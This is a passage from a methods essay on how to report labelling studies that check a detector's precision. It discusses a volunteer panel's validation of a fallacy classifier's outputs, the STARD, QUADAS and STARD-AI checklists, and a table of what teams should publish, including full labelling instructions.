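Three volunteers from outside the research team checked 72 of the arguments that the second model had kept. They knew what to label but not what the study was testing, and they never saw the classifier's output. They labelled each argument "valid", "invalid" or "borderline". The researchers had decided in advance to use the majority label and never to count "borderline" as valid. The second rule biases the result against the researchers' own claim, and readers can see the rule.

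The volunteers confirmed 67 of the 72 arguments, or 93%, with a Wilson interval of 85% to 97%. The researchers had also planted eight known fallacies, of which the three volunteers caught seven, seven and six. The majority accepted a fallacy only if at least two volunteers missed it. The volunteers made four misses in total, so the majority accepted at most two of the eight. Even if the panel accepted a quarter of all unsound arguments and never rejected a sound one, about 91% of the arguments would be sound.

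The planted fallacies were probably easier to spot than any unsound arguments among the 72, because they came from existing test sets, while the 72 had already got past a model that was looking for faults. Because Singh and colleagues planted only fallacies, they can't tell how often the volunteers rejected sound arguments. That does little harm here, since rejecting sound arguments would make the 93% figure too low. In a study of a detector's flags, either kind of mistake could make the measured precision misleading, so the team should plant both items that labellers should accept and items they should reject.

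The researchers then rescored the classifier on the arguments the volunteers had confirmed. It flagged 30 of the 53 from the news-comment collection, or 57%, so bad labels explain very little of the original 58.9%.

The paper includes the prompts given to models, with some repetitive parts shortened, but only summarises the volunteers' briefing. Readers therefore can't check whether the briefing led the volunteers to expect sound arguments. The paper's results show how much wording can matter. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the new sound arguments 13.5 points more often than the ordinary fallacy-free items when asked for the type of fallacy, but 7.7 points less often when asked only whether the argument contained a fallacy.

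### What the medical checklists cover

Medical researchers already have checklists for reporting this kind of study. STARD 2015, by Bossuyt and colleagues, has 30 items, and about a third of them apply directly to a labelling study. Researchers who follow it describe the reference standard in enough detail for someone else to replicate it (item 10b), state whether the people applying it had access to the test's results (item 13b), and explain how they handled indeterminate results (item 15).

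The University of Bristol's *QUADAS-2* is a tool for judging other people's published studies. Its questions include whether the reference standard is likely to classify cases correctly, whether every patient received the same one, and whether the analysis included all patients. Readers answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", then use the answers to judge the risk of bias as high, low or unclear. A revised version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026. According to the university, reviewers now assess each estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. This suits detector studies, because a study's precision estimate can be sound even when its recall estimate is worthless.

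STARD and QUADAS-2 both cover whether labellers knew the test's result for the item they were labelling, but neither specifically covers presumption instructions. A team could truthfully report that its labellers were blind to every verdict, even if their instructions began with "most of these flags are wrong". QUADAS-2 also includes a question on whether the conduct of the reference standard could have introduced bias, but reviewers can answer it only if they have seen the instructions.

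*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist by adding or modifying 18 items. One of them covers who annotated the data, with what experience, and how. This comes a little closer to covering the annotators' instructions, but the guideline has no item for the exact instructions they received.

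### What to publish with a precision figure

The next table lists what readers need in order to judge a measured precision, along with the closest STARD item.

| Publish | Closest STARD item |
|---|---|
| How many flags the detector raised, how the team sampled them and why it chose that number | 9, 18, 19 |
| The definition of a real case and the full instructions, word for word | 10b, in part |
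| Who the labellers were, or the model's exact version and settings | STARD-AI only |
| What labellers could see of the detector's output, and what anyone told them about its accuracy | 13b, first half only |
| Each labeller's answers before adjudication, and the rule for disputes | 10b, in part |
| The number of unclear and missing labels, and the precision under each way of counting them | 15 and 16, in part |
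| Results on planted items, separately for real cases and false alarms | none |
| Any comparison of wordings, including those that found no difference | 17, in part |
| The counts behind the precision, and its interval | 23, 24 |
| Where to read the plan that the team wrote before labelling | 28, 29 |

Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported, on average, 19.7 of the 30 checklist items.

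The instructions take the least effort to publish of anything on the list, yet they are among the easiest to leave out. Rädsch and colleagues, whose experiment showed the value of example pictures, also found that labelling instructions in medical imaging fell short of what annotators needed, in both quality and availability. A summary can't replace the full instructions, because one such as "Labellers verified each flag" could describe either column of the rewritten instruction above. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report annotation, rightly counts guidelines as available only if readers can get the document itself, not just a paragraph describing the task.

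The published document should include the examples, any slides or messages from the training session, and every revision of the instructions, with its date and the number of labels the team had collected by then. A remark in a chat channel that "these are nearly all noise" is part of the instructions if labellers read it. If the labeller is a model, the document should contain the complete prompt, including the system prompt and any earlier conversation.

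Wang and colleagues released the written instructions and raw labels for every round of human labelling. They also left the 27 disputed outputs unresolved instead of counting them as harmless. Both annotators found a disclosure in 10 of the 130 outputs, so readers can calculate that the share with a disclosure was 7.7% if none of the disputed outputs revealed anything, and 28% if all of them did. Teams often can't release private transcripts, but that is seldom a reason to withhold the labelling instructions.
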